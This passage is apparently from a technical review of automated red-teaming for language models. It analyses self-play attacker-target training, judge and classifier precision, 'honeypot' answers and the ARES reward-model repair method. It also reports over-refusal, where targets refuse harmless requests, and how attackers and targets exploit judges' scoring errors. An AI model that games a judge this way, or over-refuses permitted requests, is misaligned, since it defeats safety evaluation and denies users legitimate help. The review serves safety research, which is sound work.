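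Retraining the target during the search could make such errors accumulate. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags answers to harmless medical questions. The target learns to refuse these questions, and the score falls just as it would after fixing a real weakness. The attacker then moves on to legal questions, and later to home security. By the end, the target may refuse several kinds of harmless question, even though its measured defence rate has improved. The measured variety of attacks would also improve, because it is based on how widely the attacks spread across the classifier's own harm categories.

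Real weaknesses also become scarcer as the target improves. In the example of 100,000 prompts, suppose training removes nine-tenths of the real attacks but does not affect the blind spot, as would happen with a classifier that flags refusals. Sampling by the tenth power of the score would then produce only 37% real attacks, down from 85%. This is the same problem of a falling base rate, but here the attacker's training also steers it toward the classifier's errors.

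Yun and colleagues found little change in general ability on the same kind of benchmarks that Lee and colleagues used, but neither group tested for over-refusal. People could check the flagged outputs to see how much of the selected set resembled the tetanus question.

### Training attacker and target together

Self-play updates both the attacker and the target at every step. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model plays both roles. The system, Self-RedTeam, starts from 26,000 short requests, half harmful and half harmless. Acting as the attacker, the model rewrites harmful requests to seem innocent and harmless ones to seem suspicious. It then answers the rewritten requests as the target. The WildGuard classifier gives yes-or-no labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the answer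 is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

The target earns reward for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests, and answering harmless requests. The attacker gets the opposite reward, so it can also score by getting the target to refuse a harmless request. Unlike the GFlowNet methods, this directly trains the target not to over-refuse.

The attacker loses reward if WildGuard labels the rewritten request differently from the original. This rule is meant to keep the attacker from changing the meaning, but it also affects which of WildGuard's errors enter training. If a harmless rewrite looks so suspicious that WildGuard labels it harmful, the attacker is penalised and will write fewer like it. That protects the target from some wrong labels but also removes the harmless requests that would test it hardest. The attacker also learns to avoid disguises that make WildGuard label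 harmful requests harmless, so the target is not trained against them.

Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for an idealised version of this game, in which a reward model scores each answer from −1 to 1 and every refusal at zero. If the attacker finds a prompt whose answer scores below zero, the target can do better by refusing. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can improve, no prompt therefore draws an answer with a negative score. "Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the reward model, so a harmful answer that the model scores at 0.5 still satisfies the guarantee.

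Suppose a model trains by self-play on arithmetic problems, and the judge's pass rate rises from 72% to 94% while only 20% of the answers are correct. Of every 100 answers, 80 are wrong, and the judge passes at least 74 of those. At most about 21% of the answers it passes are correct, yet someone watching only the pass rate would see improvement. A similar failure would be much harder to notice in safety training, which has no answer key to check against.

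Liu and colleagues argue that Self-RedTeam's gains did not come from exploiting WildGuard, the training judge. Their best evidence is that a target trained with Qwen3Guard as the judge did better on eight of eleven measures than the one trained with WildGuard, even though WildGuard still scored the tests. If the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard, the target trained with WildGuard should have had the advantage. Two of the three measures that didn't improve were of compliance with harmless requests, which fell by about one percentage point or less.

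Different judges, including GPT-4o, also found fewer successful attacks when the researchers used adaptive attack methods on the trained targets. The paper's third argument, that Self-RedTeam improved on all four benchmarks with predefined labels, is weaker. The labels specify whether the target should refuse a prompt, but a person or model must still judge whether it did. On one of the four, StrongREJECT, the Llama target's refusal rate also fell slightly, from 97.1% to 95.8%. The evidence makes exploitation of a single classifier unlikely, but all the judges could still share the same errors.

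### Scores and comparisons

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) changed the training setup by using a separate attacker and target and by comparing answers instead of scoring them. In its system, AdvGame, the attacker writes two versions of a request, the target answers each version twice, and a judge model picks the better of two answers. The judge prefers the more helpful answer if the request is harmless and the one that deflects more safely if it is harmful, for instance by offering related information that can't cause harm.

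Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker when the target helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker must make the target mistake one kind of request for the other. If the attacker's goal were simply the opposite of the target's, the attacker could win by making the target produce gibberish, which neither deflects nor helps.

Comparing two answers to the same prompt can cancel some of a judge's errors. Suppose the word "kill" adds 0.4 to the harm score of any answer about frozen programs. A threshold of 0.5 might then flag every useful answer. But the error raises both scores in a pair by the same amount, so their order doesn't change and the target can still learn from the better answer.

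To test the idea, Paulus and colleagues trained a version in which the same judge scored each answer separately and the higher score decided the winner. They kept the rest of the training the same. The table shows attack success rates on three benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen target.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge compares two answers | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
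| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Judge compares, attacker doesn't improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |

Using separate scores instead of comparisons at least doubled the attack success rate on every benchmark. During training, the version with separate scores had seemed to be doing better because its own judge gave it higher rewards. The researchers call that improvement misleading and see it as a sign that models exploit scores more easily than comparisons. They don't claim that this always holds, and a better scoring judge might narrow the gap. In this experiment, whether the judge used scores or comparisons mattered more than whether the attacker kept learning.

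Comparing answers can also go wrong, because the judge relies on a label for whether the original request was harmful, which AdvGame takes from its data. If a harmless request is mislabelled as harmful, the judge will always prefer the more evasive answer, and the comparison does nothing to correct the mistake. As in MTSA, the judge also has to pick a winner when both answers are bad.

Paulus and colleagues compared their targets with Self-RedTeam's, using GPT-4o to judge the attacks. The last two columns show how often each target complied with harmless requests that look harmful.

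| Target | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | Complied, WildJailbreak | Complied, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 98.8% | 84.4% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% |

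AdvGame made attacks on Qwen far less successful and modestly reduced its compliance with harmless requests. The Llama version lost much more compliance on WildJailbreak, where it failed to comply with about 30% of the harmless requests, but it complied slightly more often than the original Llama on XSTest. WildJailbreak's harmless requests imitate elaborate attacks, while XSTest's are short questions with alarming words, so the same model could look excellent or poor at avoiding over-refusal depending on which test was used.

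The two papers give different results for Self-RedTeam's Llama version. Liu and colleagues report 93.6% compliance on WildJailbreak, compared with 72.8% in the table. Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy from the public code, so the two target models aren't the same. Training details matter, since Liu and colleagues found that a version without private reasoning before each answer complied only 52.8% of the time. They also mixed ordinary helpful answers into the final version's training.

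### Replaying failures

Training can also repeat an error many times. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Safety Self-Play, a system that saves the target's failures and returns to them later. One model again plays both attacker and target, starting from 5,000 harmful goals. A judge model scores each answer from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for fully carrying out the harmful request. The target's reward is $(5 - \text{score})/4$ and the attacker's is $(\text{score} - 1)/4$, so the two always add to 1.

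If the target's reward is below a threshold, the attack goes into a pool of failures. The system draws from the pool by priority:

$$(1 - r) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here $r$ is the target's latest reward on the attack, $N$ is the number of items in the pool, $n$ is the number of times the system has replayed the attack, and $c$ weights the second term. Low rewards and few replays both raise the priority. On each replay, the target answers again and the same judge scores the new answer. The attack leaves the pool only when the new reward reaches the threshold.

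This is sensible when the judge is right, because the target trains more on attacks it still fails to resist. But suppose the attacker rewrites a goal so loosely that it becomes a harmless question about closing a frozen program. The target explains how to do it, and the judge wrongly scores the answer 5. The target's reward is then 0, so the question enters the pool with the highest possible value for the first term. When the question comes up again, the target gives another good answer, the judge makes the same mistake, and the question stays in the pool.

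With 1,000 items in the pool and $c$ set to 1, the question would have a priority of 1.83 after nine replays. A real attack that the target half resists, with a reward of 0.4, would have a priority of 1.43 after the same number. The system would therefore keep prioritizing the misjudged question over the real weakness. Each replay also makes the helpful answer less likely, until the target refuses. The judge then scores the refusal 1, the reward rises to 1, and the system removes the question as solved. If the judge's errors are partly random, it might score a good answer correctly, and the system would remove the question sooner. If the error is systematic, the question stays in the pool until the target over-refuses or someone corrects the judge. A method called ARES makes this kind of correction to its reward model before retraining the target.

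If the target gives harmful instructions and the judge misses the harm and scores them 1, the target gets full reward and the attack never enters the target's pool. The system counts the attempt as a failure for the attacker, so it saves the goal in the attacker's separate pool. The attacker then tries the same goal again and is rewarded only when the target gives a harmful response that the judge detects.

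On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen target, training reduced the reported success rate of PAIR, which uses a language model to refine attacks step by step, from 80.4% to 2.4%. The researchers' version of MART reduced it to 12.1%. But the target's reward has no term for helpfulness, and all 5,000 starting goals are harmful, so a target that refused everything would receive the maximum reward in training. Low attack success rates can't distinguish such a target from one that recognises attacks. The attacks that survive the most replays in the pool are either the target's most persistent weaknesses or the judge's most consistent mistakes, and a person reading them could often tell which.

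## A human audit of responses that a classifier had flagged

For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, human reviewers read 6,642 answers that an automated judge had counted as successful attacks. They rated only about a fifth of the answers harmful.

The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests with its own trained classifier, and sent them to four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-32B, and two Gemma models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. They used five attack methods. Direct prompting sends the request unchanged. PAIR and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) rework it without feedback from the judge. Best-of-N tries many random variations. GCG-REINFORCE is a version of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide its search.

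A fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers had people label only the answers that scored above 0.5. Most attacks fail, so labelling the rest would have used the budget on obvious refusals. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

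Labellers saw the original request with each answer and rated the answer from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A 2 meant that the answer seemed to engage but avoided helping. Answers rated 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. The ratings measured willingness to help, not whether the help would work, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful.

The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the percentages are swapped. According to the paper, the number of answers falls from rating level 1 to level 5, so the harmful levels, 3 to 5, are the three smallest of five groups and can't hold more than 60% of the answers. The harmful share is 1,437 of 6,642, or 21.6%, which is StrongREJECT's precision on this set. If the human labels are wrong 5% of the time in both directions, Rogan and Gladen's correction lowers that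 to about 18%.

Level 1, the category for explicit refusals, was larger than level 2, so it held more than half of the 5,205 harmless answers. StrongREJECT's most common mistake was therefore flagging answers that labellers put in level 1, which it did at least 2,600 times. Some of these answers may have been garbled or irrelevant text, which has no level of its own on the scale.

All 100 requests were harmful, so these errors wouldn't cause much over-refusal if developers paired the flagged prompts with refusals. They would mostly add prompts that the target already resists. The errors do more damage when the score is used as a reward. An attacker would receive reward for prompts that failed, and a target rewarded with one minus the score, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, would lose reward for refusing.

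### Adding a second judge

Developers who distrust a first judge can run a second one over the answers it flagged. The researchers tested other judges on a subset of 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pair of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama's answers to direct prompts and on 58% of the larger Gemma's. JailJudge's area under the ROC curve on Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 with GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 with GCG.

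A judge this weak barely improves a selected set. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy over all requests as 57% in one place and 53% in another. If the higher figure is right and a judge errs equally often on harmful and harmless answers, it would keep about 819 harmful and 2,238 harmless answers from the 6,642. The share of harmful answers would rise from 22% to 27%, but the judge would discard more than 600 harmful answers.

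Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because their mistakes overlapped. Judges that were right 51–59% of the time overall were right only 17–30% of the time on answers that every other judge had got wrong. Part of this overlap may come from judges that flag too much, since they would all be wrong on the same harmless answers. The judges' average scores didn't clearly match the human ratings either.

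Keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges did best raised their average accuracy to 70%. This smaller set could help researchers compare attacks. But if developers dropped the other 59 requests from training, the target model would not be trained on the ones whose results are hardest to judge.

A much more accurate second judge, one that kept 90% of the harmful answers among the 6,642 and only 5% of the harmless ones, would leave about 1,293 harmful answers and 260 harmless ones, raising precision to 83%. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) repeated an analysis of Best-of-N attacks on two Qwen models with labels that required two judges to agree, so the second judge could reject the first one's flags.

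### Correcting attack success rates

A judge's low precision can change which attack looks strongest. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each method's success rate by the judge's precision on that method's answers. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on repeated sampling.

The researchers advise collecting several flagged answers for each request, not just the first. If the judge's errors were independent, then at a precision of 22%, three flagged answers would include at least one real success 52% of the time, and ten would 91% of the time. Extra answers are less informative when errors cluster on particular requests.

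Multiplying a success rate by precision can only lower it. This corrects for false flags but can't account for harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody read the answers that scored 0.5 or less.

Labelling only flagged answers can also hide changes during an attack. The researchers found that human-rated harm stayed roughly level as the attacks ran longer, but this could happen even if the attacks were producing more harmful answers. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1% of answers early in a search and 30% late in it, and a fifth of the flagged answers are harmful at both points. The target would be giving thirty times as many harmful answers by the end, while the harmful share of the flagged answers would stay the same. The researchers themselves suggest that their filter removed many refusals from the early stages and so made the answers there look more harmful.

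### Why judges do well on ordinary tests

These results show how well a second judge re-sorts the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. They don't measure any judge's accuracy over all answers, because nobody labelled the unflagged ones. A judge can be very accurate over all answers and still be useless for re-sorting the flagged ones.

Suppose a target gives 10,000 answers, and a first judge flags 1,000 of them, of which 216 are harmful. For simplicity, assume the other 9,000 are all plain refusals. A second judge passes every plain refusal but flags 90% of the answers that the first judge flagged, harmful and harmless alike. Over all 10,000 answers, the second judge has a true-positive rate of 90%, a false-positive rate of 7% and an accuracy of 93%. On the flagged set, however, precision stays at 22%, and on a balanced sample of those answers the second judge would be right half the time.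 Applying its overall rates to the flagged set would give a mistaken precision estimate of 77%.

Ordinary test sets usually contain many answers that are easy to classify. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared HarmBench's classifier with the majority vote of three people on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set. The classifier agreed with the majority 90.1% of the time, caught 97.4% of the harmful answers and had a precision of 83.5%. Three general models prompted to act as judges caught only between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers in the same set.

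The classifier's figures imply that about 45% of the 596 answers were harmful and that it flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If only 5% of the answers had been harmful, the same error rates would have given it a precision of 24%. The rarity of harmful answers could therefore explain a precision as low as StrongREJECT's, even for a judge that performed as well as it had in validation, but not the near-chance results on the balanced subset, where half of the answers were harmful.

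A high rate of agreement can also be largely due to chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point out that raw agreement, the usual way to validate a judge, doesn't correct for this and overstates how well judges discriminate. If people label 78% of answers harmless, a judge that never flags anything will agree with them 78% of the time.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tests six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. One set, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini and excludes refusals. Of these answers, 73 are successful attacks and the other 257 (78%) are harmless. A judge that prompts a model with StrongREJECT's rubric agreed with the human labels on 93.0% of the answers, and its F1 score of 85.0 implies that about 81% of its flags were right. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and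 scores the answer on each, agreed on 95.2%. A judge from JailbreakBench, which gives one overall verdict, agreed on 85.5%, but only 64.7% of its flags were right.

Mu's results show that removing refusals doesn't by itself reduce judges' accuracy to chance. They also make it unlikely that the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did poorly simply because they were too old or too small. Mu's prompted judges used a recent Qwen model, but HarmBench's classifier, which is based on the older Llama 2, still reached 88.3% on the other set.

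The more likely reason is that one judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless answer in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so these were the answers that another judge was most likely to get wrong too. The two studies also used different target models and attacks, which can change a judge's error rates. To find out whether a second filter will help, a developer therefore has to test it on answers that the first filter has flagged, because its accuracy on an ordinary test set could be misleading.

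### Answers designed to draw false flags

Whether a flag is false also depends on what counts as harm. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count useless instructions as harmful if the model seemed willing to help. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) treat such instructions as a lesser harm and train models so that, when they fail, they produce useless instructions rather than working ones.

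In this method, a honeypot is an answer that looks like compliance with a harmful request but would be of little help in carrying it out. In one example, a user asks how to create malware that steals personal information, and the answer recommends a "ghost protocol" that begins with tapping the left Ctrl key three times. StrongREJECT scored this answer 0.91, compared with 0.98 for an answer that offered real guidance.

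Simko and colleagues used an uncensored Qwen model to write the honeypots, then compared them with harmful answers from an existing training set. Four of the five judges in the table are common safety classifiers. The fifth, the actionability judge, is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard with a policy of flagging only workable instructions and passing honeypots. Six outside AI safety researchers supplied the human ratings.

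| Measure | Harmful answers | Honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by HarmBench | 96.2% | 90.6% |
| Flagged by StrongREJECT | 93.9% | 84.3% |
| Flagged by JailJudge | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| Flagged by WildGuard | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| Flagged by the actionability judge | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| Human rating of practical use, 0 to 4 | 3.38 | 1.50 |

Suppose a pool held equal numbers of honeypots and workable instructions, and developers wanted only the workable instructions. Selecting the answers that HarmBench flagged would give a precision of 51.5%, hardly better than the 50% expected from random selection. The actionability judge would reach 68%. JailJudge and WildGuard would do slightly worse than random selection because they flag honeypots more often than workable instructions.

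The training doesn't reward honeypots outright. In the simpler of two defences, the model incurs a penalty whenever it makes either a harmful answer or a honeypot too probable. The penalty is

$$\max(0,\ \tau - L)^2$$

where $L$ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. At the default $\tau$ of 5, the penalty disappears once the typical token has a probability below about 1 in 150. A further term ranks the two kinds of answer to the same request:

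$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_{\text{honeypot}} - s_{\text{harmful}} - m)\big)$$

Here $s$ is an answer's average log-probability per token, $m$ is the margin by which the honeypot should lead, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss reacts. The model learns to avoid both answers, but the harmful one more strongly. Simko and colleagues added the same ranking to circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the internal activity associated with harmful answers.

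They then trained an attacker with reinforcement learning to raise StrongREJECT's score. The table shows the attacker's success rate according to three judges, first against a target trained without honeypots and then against one trained with them. Both targets have 8 billion parameters.

| Target and defence | StrongREJECT | WildGuard | Actionability judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, probability penalty | 69.1% → 41.2% | 96.6% → 92.7% | 58.1% → 32.2% |
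| Llama, circuit breaking | 24.7% → 33.5% | 98.0% → 95.6% | 12.7% → 20.0% |
| Qwen, probability penalty | 62.6% → 42.5% | 89.8% → 80.5% | 59.5% → 39.0% |
| Qwen, circuit breaking | 49.2% → 42.5% | 97.1% → 93.7% | 44.4% → 8.3% |

Honeypots made attacks less successful in three of the four cases, but the measured benefit depended on the judge. Across all the main experiments, success rates fell by an average of 38% as measured by the actionability judge, but only 5% as measured by WildGuard.

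Human raters also found the Qwen target's answers less useful to an attacker. On the scale from 0 to 4, the average rating fell from 2.43 to 1.71 with the probability penalty and from 1.95 to 0.84 with circuit breaking. Much of the improvement with circuit breaking came from more frequent refusals, which rose from 25% to 57% of the answers.

In another experiment, HarmBench counted 58% of attacks as successful with no preference for honeypots and 66% with the strongest preference. But the share of these successes that were actionable fell from 58% to 43%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attacks that drew workable instructions, which fell from about 34% to 29%. Because of the false flags, a developer who chose the version with the lower HarmBench success rate would have picked the one that gave attackers more usable help.

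Honeypots made the Llama target with circuit breaking easier to attack, as the table shows. In another test by Simko and colleagues, they made three of the four defended models more vulnerable to an attack that optimises a short sequence of artificial inputs on real harmful answers. For Llama with circuit breaking, that attack's average success rate across judges rose from 77% to 92%. Scores on general benchmarks, which don't cover over-refusal, changed little.

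Making the honeypots as useless as possible didn't help either. When Simko and colleagues trained Llama with the most nonsensical ones, the actionability judge rated every response that HarmBench counted as a successful attack as containing workable instructions. With the most convincing honeypots, the share was 47%. The researchers suggest that nonsense is too unlike a real harmful answer to influence how the model fails. But the judge also flagged 76% of the most convincing honeypots, so many of them may have contained workable instructions themselves. The results for Qwen showed no clear pattern.

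Honeypots can waste the time of an outside attacker who relies on a judge that is cheap to run, because the attacker has to find out which apparent successes would work. They can cause the same problem for developers who attack their own model. An attacker model trained with StrongREJECT as its reward would get nearly full reward for eliciting a honeypot, so training would do little to push it toward prompts that elicit working instructions. Developers who train with honeypots therefore need a judge that can distinguish honeypots from real help. Even the actionability judge, whose instructions describe honeypots, flagged 36% of them.

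## ARES: correcting the reward model before retraining the target model

Developers who catch a classifier misjudging answers can retrain it before using it again. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) at Amazon and Stony Brook University do this with a reward model. If the target model gives a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly, further training makes that answer more likely. Most automated red-teaming ignores such cases. ARES searches for them and uses them to correct the reward model before retraining the target.

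The experiments were small, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target and a 4-billion-parameter reward model. The results come from single runs, according to the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the paper (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), so small differences between them could be due to chance.

### Testing two models with one attack

The attacker is a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, modified so that it no longer refuses requests. It builds each prompt from a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a digital forensics expert asks for detailed steps for faking a video of someone speaking, supposedly to educate a jury. The attacker also writes a harmful answer and a safe answer to each prompt.

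The system then keeps only the prompts that the moderation classifier ShieldGemma flags. The target answers each remaining prompt, and a judge model scores the answer from 0, a complete refusal, to 5. Any score above 0 counts as unsafe, including a 1 for a vague or ambiguous reply. The reward model separately scores the attacker's two prepared answers, which exposes its mistakes even when the target refuses.

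If ShieldGemma fails to flag a disguised harmful prompt, that prompt never reaches the target model, so the search loses some of its best attacks. If ShieldGemma wrongly flags a harmless question about a frozen program, the judge will probably count a helpful answer as unsafe, because its instructions present every request as one that the model should not comply with.

After 500 rounds of uniform sampling, the system starts to favour whatever has worked. Each time a topic, persona, goal or tactic contributes to a successful attack, the system multiplies its sampling weight by

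$$1 + 0.2\,\frac{s}{5} + 0.2\,\min\left(\frac{r}{40},\,1\right)$$

where $s$ is the judge's score and $r$ is the reward model's. The system limits any single weight to 0.15 and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Training on prompts from this adaptive search gave a safety rate of 95% on HarmBench's harmful requests, compared with 88% for uniform sampling.

Wrong flags also bias the search. If the judge scores a safe answer 1 and the reward model scores it 20, the weights behind that prompt rise by 14%. Five such flags would nearly double them before rescaling.

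### Deciding which model to repair

ARES sorts the failures by which model made the mistake.

| Failure | Target's answer | Reward model's score for a harmful answer | What ARES repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | Safe | High | Reward model |
| Target only | Harmful | Low | Target |
| Both | Harmful | High | Reward model, then target |

The researchers repair the reward model by fine-tuning it on pairs of answers in which the safe answer should rank above the harmful one. The harmful answer comes from the attacker if only the reward model failed, and from the target if the target failed too. They then train the target by reinforcement learning on the prompts that drew harmful answers, using the repaired reward model to supply the reward.

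Repairing the reward model first matters because retraining compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for help disabling a colleague's security program, and the target model refuses three times and gives instructions once. The unrepaired reward model scores each refusal 4 and the instructions 8, for an average of 5. The instructions are 3 points above average, so training makes them more likely. If the repaired reward model still scores each refusal 4 but scores the instructions 0, the average is 3, and training makes refusals more likely.

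The sorting can also mistake a correct reward model for a faulty one. If the judge wrongly flags a safe answer and the reward model rightly scores it highly, the case looks like a failure of both models. Suppose the judge flags 1,000 answers, 960 harmful and 40 safe. If the reward model scores 90% of each group correctly, the apparent joint failures consist of 96 harmful answers and 36 safe ones, so 27% are mislabeled. If it scores 99% of each group correctly, about 80% are mislabeled. Training on the mislabeled cases would teach the reward model to rank a good answer below a refusal.

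This calculation assumes that the reward model scores the target's own answer, as Liang and colleagues' description of joint failures implies. Failures of the reward model alone may be mislabeled, because the label "harmful" comes from the attacker that wrote the answer. If the attacker writes something useless or innocent, the reward model may be right to score it highly.

### What repairing both models achieved

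The researchers started with a target model that they had trained only for helpfulness. The table compares it with three versions that had safety training. The safety rate is the share of answers that a judge model scored 0, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| | Helpfulness training only | Public safety data, both models trained | ARES data, target only | ARES data, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
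| Safety examples | – | 10,800 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Safety rate, StrongREJECT requests | 79% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Safety rate, HarmBench requests | 75% | 88% | 86% | 95% |
| Wrong refusals, XSTest | 7% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| MMLU | 48% | 61% | 58% | 56% |

Repairing both models left 5% of HarmBench answers unsafe, compared with 14% when the researchers trained only the target and kept the original reward model. Repairing both also used a third more examples, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the harm done by the reward model's errors. The paper doesn't test repairing the target alone with 4,000 examples, which would separate the two effects.

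Full repair reached 91% on HarmBench with only 2,000 examples, five points above the target-only version with 3,000. This suggests that the extra examples don't explain the whole improvement and that repairing the reward model probably helped too, although each figure comes from one run.

Liang and colleagues argue that training the target with an unrepaired reward model would perpetuate the failures that the two models share. Their results support a weaker claim, because retraining only the target, with the original reward model, still gained 15 of the 18 points that full repair gained on StrongREJECT and 11 of the 20 on HarmBench. The original reward model must have ranked answers correctly on most of these prompts, or training with it would not have made the target so much safer.

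The researchers also tested the reward model directly on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. On the benchmark's DoNotAnswer requests, which a model should refuse, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. Pairwise accuracy was a poor guide to MART's fixed thresholds, but it is more informative here because the target model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

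### Over-refusal data as a counterweight

ARES corrects the reward model only where it scores harmful answers too high. It doesn't look for helpful answers to harmless questions that score too low. Training the reward model only on the first kind of error would lead it to reward the target model for refusing more often.

To counter this, the researchers add data for both models from *FalseReject* (2025), a collection of 16,000 requests that look toxic but deserve an answer, along with suitable responses. When they left this data out, wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 10% to 19% (from about 25 to about 48 of its 250 harmless prompts), and the safety rate on StrongREJECT rose from 97% to 99%. The extra data therefore prevented almost half of the wrong refusals but lowered measured safety by two percentage points.

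General helpfulness data had a similar but smaller effect. Without it, wrong refusals rose to 14% and the MMLU score fell from 56% to 51%. Wrong refusals also depended on the attack prompts. When the researchers trained only the target model on 3,000 prompts from their version of APRT, it wrongly refused 19% of XSTest prompts, compared with 9% for ARES prompts.

Over-refusal data can't correct a particular wrong flag unless it contains similar requests. On the harmless XSTest questions in RewardBench, the repaired reward model scored the helpful answer higher 93.4% of the time, down from 95.2% before the repair, even though its training data included FalseReject. This small drop is in the direction one-sided repair would produce.

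XSTest may also miss the over-refusal that ARES is most likely to cause. The attacker is instructed to write disguised requests of 100 to 200 words that read like routine memos, emails or other professional documents. A target could become overcautious about long requests from auditors and forensics experts, much as the CHASE target did about fiction, without doing any worse on XSTest's short questions.

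### The judge's errors in the second round

When Liang and colleagues attacked the repaired system again, the "vulnerability discovery rate" fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. They say the remaining failures are of a different kind, often involving complex reasoning or ambiguous requests where the line between help and harm is subjective. They argue that removing these failures would typically make a model too cautious.

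A check of the judge suggests another explanation. Three people labelled 100 randomly chosen prompts and answers from the search, using the judge's own rubric. They agreed with every score of 0 and, on average, with 96% of the higher scores.

If the discovery rate is the share of answers that the judge flagged, then the judge flagged 635 out of 1,000 first-round answers, and about 25 of those flags were wrong. It correctly passed the other 365. The 1,000 answers therefore included about 390 safe ones, and the judge flagged about 25 of them, a false-positive rate of about 6.5%.

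At that rate, the judge would flag about 65 of 1,000 answers from a target that never did anything harmful. In the second round it flagged only 43. The correction for judge error, which Lee and colleagues recommend, gives

$$\frac{0.043 - 0.065}{1 - 0.065} \approx -2.4\%$$

That is impossible, so the false-positive rate must have fallen after the repair. A fall is plausible because a firm refusal is easier to recognise than a cautious answer. But then we can't use the first-round check to work out how many of the 43 flags were right, which could be anywhere from none to all of them.

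Fiedler found that reusing error rates does the most harm when the gap $t - f$ is small. The correction fails here even though the judge has a large gap, about 93 points, because a shift of a few points in $f$ is as large as the entire rate in the second round.

The calculation depends on how Liang and colleagues counted discoveries, which they don't define precisely. They call the drop a fall in "attack success rate", which suggests that they counted harmful answers from the target. The flow chart in their published version labels all three failure types "not safe", which would mean that the judge flagged every discovery. In the text, however, they write that the target behaves safely when only the reward model fails.

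If such cases made up a third of the discoveries in both rounds, the judge flagged about 42% of answers in the first round and 2.9% in the second. Its implied false-positive rate would then also be about 2.9%, so every flag in the second round could still be a false positive.

The sample is also too small to settle the matter. If it had the same mix as the search, it contained about 64 flagged and 36 unflagged answers, and the labellers disagreed with two or three of the flags. With one fewer disagreement, the false-positive rate would be about 4%, just under the second-round figure. The labellers found no harm in the unflagged answers, but with only about 36 of them, up to 8% of all unflagged answers could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the judge would have missed 77 harmful answers per 1,000 in the second round, more than it flagged.

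The paper calls the labellers independent, but the checklist describes them as colleagues from the same research team. They used the judge's rubric, so their agreement with the judge mainly shows that it applied the rubric as intended. The rubric also counts any vague engagement as unsafe, which makes agreement easier than if labellers had to decide whether an answer would help someone cause harm. That difference and the high share of unsafe answers in the first round may help explain why precision was 96% here and only 22% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

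Liang and colleagues could still be right about the remaining failures. But ambiguous cases would also dominate if most of the remaining flags were mistakes, since people and judges disagree most about such cases. If the flagged answers are harmful, developers face the trade-off that Liang and colleagues describe. If they are safe, developers should correct the judge instead, because training on them would increase over-refusal without removing any harm. Even if the second search had used all 15,000 attempts its settings allow, a rate of 4.3% would come to only 645 cases, few enough for people to read.

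The judge's errors could also affect the reported gains. Liang and colleagues say that ARES avoids circularity because the target trains against the repaired reward model, not the judge. But the judge selects the target's failures for training, and a judge with the same scale measures the result, so a kind of harmful answer that always scores 0 would be missed in both steps. The attacker's prepared answers partly address this, since the system can use them to find errors in the reward model that the judge would miss. A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with at least 97% of the verdicts on the same 100 answers, which makes errors specific to one judge less likely but doesn't rule out shared ones.

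### Other ways to learn from a classifier's errors

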